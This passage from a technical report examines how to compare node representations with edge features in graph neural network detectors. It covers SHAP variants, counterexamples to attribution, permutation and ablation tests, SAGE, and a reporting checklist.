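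Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, worked about as well. The marginal version then recovered more of the true genes than it had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional estimates took six hours.

For node representations and edge features, this suggests choosing the version that fits the question. The marginal version is better for finding out what a particular prediction head uses, preferably with each category as one player so that no coalition contains only part of an embedding. The conditional version is better for finding out which category carries information about the output. If a study doesn't say which version it used, as Feng and colleagues' doesn't, readers can't tell which question it answered.

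Because the two versions differ only when inputs are correlated, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors. That would remove the disagreement, but it could also defeat the purpose of comparing node representations with edge features. For example, if a node number and an edge feature both reflect how busy a server is, the underlying factor is the server's workload, which belongs to neither category.

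### A score of zero doesn't make an input safe to discard

A small average absolute SHAP value doesn't guarantee that a model can do without an input, so a smaller score alone isn't enough reason for a team that wants a lighter detector to drop a category. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a value of exactly zero doesn't guarantee this. In their main counterexample, the real values of two inputs form a ring when plotted. The first input has a marginal SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the output clearly depends on it. This is possible because marginal SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and they used an optimisation program to choose outputs there that cancel the input's effect.

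A smaller example, constructed for this report, works the same way. Three types of sender (the node input) use two protocols (the edge feature). Only three combinations of sender type and protocol occur in the data, each equally often.

| Sender | Protocol | In the data? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TCP | Yes | 1 |
| B | TCP | Yes | −1 |
| C | UDP | Yes | 0 |
| A | UDP | No | −5 |
| B | UDP | No | 5 |
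| C | TCP | No | 0 |

The average output is 0. For a flow from A, adding the sender first changes the expected output to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−5) = −1, because a third of the background flows use UDP. Adding the protocol first leaves the expected output at 0, and adding the sender then raises it to 1. The sender's Shapley value is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. The calculation for B is the same with the signs reversed, so its sender value is also 0, as is C's.

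The node score is therefore zero for every real flow, and the edge score is 2/3. But A and B both use TCP, so their outputs can differ only because of the sender. The conditional version, which never uses the three missing combinations, gives all the credit to the sender instead.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values. This breaks the correlations and adds the missing combinations. In the example, the node score rises to 2/3 and the edge score to 8/9.

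They prove that if an input's values are zero for every combination in this extended data, the model doesn't depend on the input anywhere in it. They also prove a version for small scores. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, there are d inputs, and an input's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the input matches the model with an average squared error below

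d² × ε

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for how far its result is from the one it would reach with unlimited data. The bound applies even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values badly.

The bound is too loose to help with 520 separate inputs, since d² is 270,400. Guaranteeing an average squared error below 0.01 would require a score below 0.00000004. A score that a study reports as 0.0000 could be as high as 0.00005, which gives a bound of 13.5. This bound is uninformative because the squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

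If each category were treated as one player, d² would be only 4, so a score of 0.001 would guarantee an average squared error below 0.004. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the theorem for single inputs, but their argument relies on sets of independently drawn inputs, so it should extend to whole categories if the analyst shuffles each category as a block.

The guarantee also has limits that a larger sample wouldn't remove. It applies only to the shuffled data and to discarding a single input. If real flows make up a tiny part of the shuffled data, the error on them could be much larger. And if 512 numbers in the node representations each have a small effect, dropping any one of them may be harmless even though dropping them all ruins the model's predictions.

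Exact cancellation seems unlikely to arise by accident in an ordinary trained model, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their examples deliberately. But training does little to constrain a head's output for input combinations absent from the training data, so partial cancellation is plausible. Cancellation can also be intentional. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used outputs for unrealistic inputs to make an unfair model look fair. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend other methods as the first choice for deciding which inputs to discard.

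A large score doesn't show that an input is necessary either. When the edge feature s and z are exact copies and the model reads only s, s gets all the marginal credit. The team could still replace s with z without changing any prediction.

### Credit for an input the prediction doesn't need

The opposite error is to assume that any input with a non-zero attribution played a part in the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and minimal if no input can be removed without losing that guarantee.

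In one example, a model has three yes-or-no inputs. Its output equals x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of these input values does, so x₃ is irrelevant. Assuming that every combination of inputs is equally likely, the Shapley formula gives −1/4 to x₁, −3/8 to x₂ and 1/8 to x₃.

The irrelevant input gets credit because the reference includes cases where x₁ is 0 and the output depends on x₃. A relevant input can also get no credit. A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), gives a function of four inputs that outputs 1 for 0111, 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and 0 otherwise. For the case 0011, the first two inputs are enough to guarantee an output of 0, and so are the second and fourth. The third input is therefore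 irrelevant and the fourth is relevant, but the third has a Shapley value of 1/12 and the fourth has a value of 0.

The same paper proves that functions with these faults exist for any number of inputs above two or three. The problem therefore isn't confined to tiny examples, but the proofs don't show how often trained models behave this way. They cover only yes-or-no inputs with every combination equally likely, conditions far from those of a graph model.

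Defenders of Shapley values can also reply that sufficiency is a different question. A Shapley value measures how much an input changes the output on average as other inputs become known, and 1/8 is the correct value for x₃. They are right, but this also means that a non-zero attribution doesn't show that the model needed the input for this prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score based on listing all the minimal sufficient sets, which is zero for irrelevant inputs and non-zero for relevant ones. They accept that it would be difficult to compute for complex models. Another way to respect relevance is to keep Shapley's formula and set v(S) to 1 if the coalition S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the four-input example, the inputs would then get 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. However, a guarantee that holds for every possible value of the other inputs is very demanding, so for a head with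 520 continuous inputs, almost every input might be relevant, and the score would help little in comparing categories.

The switch example matters in practice when comparing classes. Suppose a detector uses the node representations for UDP flows and only the byte count for TCP flows. An analyst who explains TCP flows against a background of all flows will find a non-zero node score, although the model never uses the nodes for those flows. Using only TCP flows as background reduces the node score to zero.

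### What would a small change do?

Attributions also don't reliably show how a prediction changes when an input changes slightly. For example, two models might each have a single input, x, with a baseline of 0. The first outputs x everywhere. The second outputs x when x is above 0.5 and 3 − 5x otherwise. At x = 1 both models output 1, and raising x slightly raises both outputs by the same amount. But at the baseline the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs 3. Subtracting these from the output of 1 gives x an attribution of 1 in the first model and −2 in the second.

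*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) reports a general version of this result, in which SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions to two piecewise linear models that behave identically around the case being explained. According to Sarpong and Commey, a related theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

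These results mean that a positive score for the byte count doesn't imply that more bytes would raise the attack probability. To test whether they would, the analyst can raise the byte count a little and run the model again. The attributions are still meaningful, because the two models differ in how their outputs compare with the baseline.

VARSHAP changes the Shapley method by drawing substitute values from a narrow distribution around the explained case and measuring how much fixing an input reduces the variance of the output. This keeps the explanation local but changes the scale. In a linear model, an input's score is proportional to the square of its weight, so if two inputs vary equally and their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, their VARSHAP scores are in the ratio 9 to 1. A ratio between nodes and edges would therefore not be comparable with one from ordinary Shapley values.

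### Attributions don't reveal causes in the world

The marginal version has a causal justification that is easy to read too much into. Janzing and colleagues separate a real object's properties from the numbers fed into a model, and their argument requires only that changing those numbers changes the output. In the real world, the class may cause the features. For example, a flooding attack causes a high packet count. Editing the packet count in a flow record may change the model's prediction, but it won't stop the attack.

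*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) describes the same gap in medicine. If a model predicts deaths in an intensive care unit, anyone who uses its attributions to choose which medication to change is assuming that the change would affect patients, not just the model's output.

An input can get a high score even when it has no relation to the outcome. Suppose attacks are equally common on busy and quiet servers, and attacks and busy servers both increase traffic. Let y be 1 for an attack and −1 otherwise, let z be 1 for a busy server and −1 for a quiet one, and let all four combinations be equally common. If traffic is s = y + z, a model that computes s − z recovers y perfectly.

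With the marginal version, the node input z and the edge feature s both have an average absolute attribution of 1. The model needs z to remove the server's ordinary workload from the traffic figure. But someone who saw z's negative weight might wrongly conclude that busy servers are safer. The conditional version doesn't solve the problem, since it still gives z an average of 0.25.

Statisticians call s a collider because two variables both cause it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that colliders can create misleading attributions even in problems with only two inputs, and that correcting them requires knowing the causal structure. The paper proposes a method that uses this structure to remove the false associations. In tests on artificial and real data, some associations disappeared or changed direction.

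The right split between two correlated inputs can also depend on which one causes the other. Bucur (2025) compares three ways to divide the output of a linear model that reads only the second of two inputs. Let the first be a node number z and the second an edge feature s, and suppose that s is expected to equal 0.9 times z. If both are 1 and the output is s, the three splits are:

| Rule | Node | Edge |
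|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 0 | 1 |
| Even split | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Root cause | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The root-cause split makes sense only if z causes s. The two could also be correlated because s causes z, because something else causes both, or because each affects the other. Feng and colleagues assume that nodes influence edge features, which is reasonable for the machines themselves. But when message passing includes edge features, those features also influence the node representations, which are partly computed from them.

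*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that a variable's importance in an inaccurate model needn't match its importance in the process that produced the data. The balanced accuracy on the computer network data was 0.523, so attributions there are a weak basis for claims about how attacks work. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee a match, because the mismatch also occurs in the model that computes s − z, which is always right.

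Average absolute attributions did recover true causes in the gene experiment, but Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response directly from the genes, so no gene was a consequence of the response and all 40 causes were among the inputs. Flow statistics are different, because an attack helps to produce them. In such cases, attributions can at most suggest what to investigate. If a detector gives a high score to connections on a certain port, a security team could close that port on a random selection of machines and compare how many machines in each group are compromised.

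## Which other tests compare nodes with edges, and what do they find?

Average absolute attributions show how far each category moves a model's output, but not whether the movement makes the predictions more accurate. Several other tests use the true labels to measure how much worse a model does without a category. They differ mainly in how they remove the category.

### Shuffling a category at test time

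The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001. The analyst leaves the trained model as it is and scrambles part of its input. In the form given by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, the importance of an input is

average loss with the input shuffled − average loss on the original data

The same formula works for a whole category. To test the edge features of a flow classifier, the analyst replaces each flow's entire list S_ij with that of another randomly chosen flow, keeps the original z_i, z_j and label, and measures the loss again. To test the nodes, the analyst replaces z_i and z_j together with the pair from another flow and keeps the original S_ij. Repeating each shuffle 20 times on 1,000 flows takes about 41,000 runs of the head, a fifth as many as the group Shapley values required.

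The result shows how much this particular model's accuracy depends on each flow having its own values. The main flaw is that shuffling can create impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Part of the extra loss may come from the model seeing such unrealistic inputs rather than from the missing information. SHAP has the same problem. Shuffling S_ij as a block keeps the bytes and packets consistent with each other, but it can still give a temperature sensor the traffic of a video server.

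Shuffling one feature at a time can make it inconsistent with the rest of the input, and this is especially likely in graphs. In *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks*, Henderson, Gould and colleagues (2025) predicted how many instructions controllers would issue in the next ten minutes. The nodes are aircraft, with 14 features each, and the edges have two features, separation distance and closing speed. They shuffled node and edge features one at a time. But an edge exists only where two aircraft have overlapping altitude ranges, so shuffling the altitudes alone leaves edges between aircraft whose ranges no longer overlap.

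Borgonovo and colleagues' remedy is to predict an input from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They first transform each input to follow a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. The resulting score measures only the information that the other inputs lack. If the node representations predict an edge feature perfectly, there are no errors to shuffle, so the feature scores zero however heavily the model relies on it.

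Permutation scores are also on a different scale from attributions. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect predictor and squared error, the permutation score equals the average squared change in the output. As with VARSHAP, an attribution ratio of 3 to 1 in a linear model therefore becomes 9 to 1. An analyst can compare the two methods' rankings but not their ratios.

Message passing also complicates the test when the analyst shuffles raw node features instead of finished representations. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows that shuffling a feature breaks its relationship with the labels, the connections and the other features at once. The measured drop can be small if connected nodes usually have the same label.

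### Removing a category and retraining

An ablation study trains a second model without the category. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, write the importance of an input as

average loss of the model trained without it − average loss of the full model

The second model is never given scrambled inputs, which avoids the problem of impossible combinations. The test shows whether a model needs the category, but not whether the existing model uses it. Covert and colleagues note that an ablation study finds two perfectly correlated inputs unimportant, because each can replace the other. To compare nodes with edges, the analyst also has to remove the edge features from message passing, or the "node-only" model will still receive them.

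Faber and colleagues ran an early version of this comparison in 2021. They trained one model on node features alone, one on the connections alone (with every node feature set to 1), and several full graph networks, 100 times each on 13 datasets. These are the percentages of cases that each type of model reliably solved on four of them:

| Dataset | Features only | Connections only | At least one of the two | Best graph network |
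|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.6 | 34.6 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| Citeseer | 54.4 | 41.2 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 65.8 | 41.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Mutag | 45.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

On Cora, removing the connections lowers the score by 24 points, and removing the features lowers it by 48. On Mutag, a set of molecules, removing the features doesn't lower the score, because the connections-only model solved every case that the features-only model did.

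On Citeseer and OGBN-Arxiv, the full network solved fewer cases than the two simpler models solved between them. One type of graph network solved only 64.6 per cent of the Citeseer cases that the connections-only model solved. How much removing a category hurts performance therefore depends partly on how well training combined the two sources.

"Reliably solved" is also a lenient standard, because a case can count as solved even if most of the trained models got it wrong. Cora has seven classes, so guessing would be right in about 14 of 100 runs, and the test Faber and colleagues used requires only about 27 correct runs.

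*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) compares node features with connections without using labels. It computes the distances between nodes once from the connections and once from the features, then measures how much the two sets differ. A large difference suggests that the connections and features contain complementary information, but it can't show whether either one helps with a particular prediction.

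### Ablations on graphs built from language models

The closest recent parallels use graphs that describe what a language model did while writing an answer. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) presents CHARM, which uses these graphs to detect false or unsupported statements. Each token is a node. An edge joins two tokens if one received enough weight, or attention, when the language model processed the other, and the edge features are those attention scores. The node features are each token's attention to itself and, optionally, the language model's internal activations at that token.

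Frasca and colleagues also tested simpler detectors that average either the node features or the edge features over each token's neighbours, with no trained message passing. Each score below is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination above a random correct output, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Node features averaged | Edge features averaged | CHARM, attention only | CHARM with activations |
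|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (questions about a document) | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| CNN (news summaries) | 70.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| Movies (factual recall) | 78.6 | 54.9 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Winobias (bias in interpreting references) | 63.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Math (arithmetic reasoning) | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 |

The two simple detectors score within two points of each other on four datasets. On Movies, the node features score much higher, although the edge features might do better with a method that loses less detail than averaging.

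Adding activations improved the score by 7.4 points on Winobias and lowered it by 4.5 on CNN. An ideal detector could ignore unhelpful inputs, so the drop on CNN reflects how this detector learned from limited data. Frasca and colleagues suggest that it picked up spurious correlations.

In another test, removing the graph lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.8 on CNN and from 81.7 to 80.6 on Math, where the activations came from a later layer. The version without a graph uses only node features, so the 4.6-point drop on CNN reflects the loss of both the connections and the attention scores on the edges. The 1.1-point drop on Math is small given standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.2 over three training runs.

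In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested nodes and edges in finer detail. Their nodes are the steps in a language model's written reasoning. Each edge has a type, such as inference or background knowledge, and a strength. A graph network, which does not see the text, predicts whether the final answer is correct. The full model's accuracy was 70.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over 11 splits of the data.

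| Change to the input | Accuracy | Drop from 70.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference type masked | 63.0 | 7.5 |
| Background type masked | 64.2 | 6.3 |
| Observation type masked | 65.8 | 4.7 |
| Repetition type masked | 67.5 | 3.0 |
| Meta-reflection type masked | 67.6 | 2.9 |
| All edge types replaced by a constant | 66.1 | 4.4 |
| Edge strength removed | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| Node degree features removed | 66.4 | 4.1 |
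| Node position removed | 68.3 | 2.2 |

Masking the inference type alone reduced performance more than removing all the edge types together. The five drops from masking one type at a time add up to 24.4 points, but removing all the types together caused a drop of only 4.4 points. Adding up the individual drops would therefore greatly exaggerate the importance of edge types as a category.

Chance may explain part of the anomaly. If the 11 splits were independent, the gap between 63.0 and 66.1 would be less than twice its standard error. Masking only one type may also leave the network with misleading combinations, whereas a constant gives it no information. In describing the ablations, Banfi and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the network for each change, which would affect how plausible this second explanation is.

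The table doesn't show whether nodes or edges matter more. Banfi and colleagues never removed all the node features at once, and the degree features count a step's incoming and outgoing edges, so they are edge information stored on the nodes. The network probably needs the degree features because it takes weighted averages over neighbours, which makes it hard to count them.

### SAGE: dividing the accuracy

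Covert and colleagues proposed SAGE to avoid judging an input only by what happens when it is the last to arrive. SAGE uses Shapley's formula to divide the improvement in the loss. Let f_S be the model's average output given the inputs in S, so f_∅ is its average prediction. The value function is

v(S) = average loss of f_∅ − average loss of f_S

SAGE values add up to the total improvement over always giving the average prediction. An input that makes predictions worse can get a negative value. With two categories as players, the calculation needs only the same four coalitions as the group Shapley value.

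The earlier detector that adds an edge input e to 1.5 times a node input n shows the difference. Its average absolute attributions favoured n, although only e predicted the class (1 or −1) on the new network. With squared error as the loss, the values there are:

| Inputs present | Loss | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Edge only | 0 | 1 |
| Node only | 3.25 | −2.25 |
| Both | 2.25 | −1.25 |

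SAGE assigns a value of 1 to the edge input and −2.25 to the node input. The negative value shows that the node input makes the model's predictions worse.

Like other Shapley methods, SAGE can be computed in a conditional or a marginal version. Covert and colleagues define it with the conditional version, which can credit an input the model doesn't use, and they consider this desirable in some cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that crediting an unused input breaks SAGE's own standard, which defines importance as the predictive power an input provides to the model. Covert and colleagues' program, however, draws substitute values from the marginal distribution, which brings the results closer to what the model uses.

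SAGE also needs labelled data similar to the data the model will face, and it would not have revealed the problem on the detector's original network.

### Shapley values over design choices

The players can also be decisions about how to build the model. The analyst trains a separate model for each combination of decisions, uses its test accuracy as v(S), and applies Shapley's formula. This gives each decision's average contribution to accuracy over all the orders in which a team might make the decisions.

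In *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) used four players: the graph structure, the original node features, extra node features from a language model, and depth (16 layers of message passing instead of 2). For the citation networks, the extra features were 384 numbers summarising a language model's explanation of each paper. They trained every version ten times on each of nine datasets.

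Four players give 16 combinations but only 12 distinct models, because a model without the graph structure has no message passing to make deeper. For this reason, Wang and Vemuri say their figures are not strict Shapley values and call them a bookkeeping device.

They published the accuracy of every model on Cora, which makes it possible to see where the averages come from:

| Other players present | Without language-model features | With them |
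|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 16.6 |
| Original features | 57.2 | 52.9 |
| Structure | 47.3 | 32.1 |
| Structure and depth | 57.8 | 30.7 |
| Original features and structure | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| All three | 83.0 | 82.9 |

Assuming depth has no effect without structure, these accuracies give Shapley values of 42.4 points for the original features, 28.3 for structure, 1.4 for depth and −3.6 for the language-model features. These values are a recalculation, and Wang and Vemuri may have averaged slightly differently.

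Almost all of the −3.6 comes from the third and fourth rows, where random numbers replace the original features, and nobody would deploy those models. In the complete pipeline, adding the language-model features changes accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Averaging over every combination gives weight to designs that may be irrelevant to the decision.

Averaging can also hide a large effect, so Wang and Vemuri base their main claim on a direct comparison. On PubMed, another citation network, adding the language-model features to a simple neural network with no graph lowered accuracy from 72.1 to 55.1 per cent. The loss was 3 to 7 points with graph networks. It shrank to 0.4 points when half the papers were available for training instead of just 60 papers.

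As with attributions, the measured effect depends on what replaces the missing features. The language-model features lower performance by 17.0 points compared with leaving them out, but raise it by 20.3 points compared with using 384 columns of random noise instead.

A model can use node representations, edge features, both, or neither. Training each of these four versions ten times would take 40 runs, and the analyst could publish the four accuracies alongside any average.

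### When either category is enough

Ablation and attribution can disagree even when both are correct. In the earlier example, a node input z and an edge feature s were exact copies. Here, both also equal the true class, 1 or −1, and attacks and benign flows are equally common. One model outputs the average of z and s, another outputs z alone, and both are always right. The accuracy figures are in percentage points, and the SAGE values use squared error.

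| Test | Averages both: node | Averages both: edge | Reads z only: node | Reads z only: edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute attribution, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost by retraining without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The marginal attributions and the shuffling test show which model uses s, which matters if an attacker might forge it. Retraining shows that neither input is needed as long as the other is available, which helps a team decide whether to stop recording s.

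Two zeros from retraining don't mean that both categories are dispensable. Removing both would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent. The opposite pattern occurs when the class depends on whether z and s match, so that neither is any use alone:

| Case | Neither | Nodes only | Edge features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both are necessary | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

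In the second case, removing either category costs the full 50 points, so adding the two losses counts the same 50 points twice. Shapley's formula gives each category 25 points in both cases. That division is fair, but it hides the difference between the two cases, which is visible in the four accuracies.

Training all four models on Feng and colleagues' computer network would show how much accuracy each source can provide there without the other.

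### What a sound comparison reports

An accuracy-based test can also check the attributions. In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025) ranked points on the body by their SHAP values in a graph model that classifies movements. They then altered the model's connection weights at the highly ranked points and, for comparison, at random ones. Accuracy changed more when they altered the weights at the highly ranked points.

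Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies in general. For a comparison of nodes and edges, readers need at least the following:

- **Players:** single numbers, whole categories, or the raw features before message passing.
- **Value function:** what replaces an absent input, including the background data.
- **Output:** a logit, a probability or the loss, and for which class.
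- **Aggregation rule:** how single attributions become a category score, and when the signs are dropped.
- **Dimensions:** the number of inputs in each category.
- **Sample:** how many predictions, how the analyst chose them, and the mix of classes.
- **Error bars:** the variation between samples and between training runs.
- **An accuracy-based check:** the loss after shuffling each category, or the accuracy of models trained with neither category, each one alone, and both.
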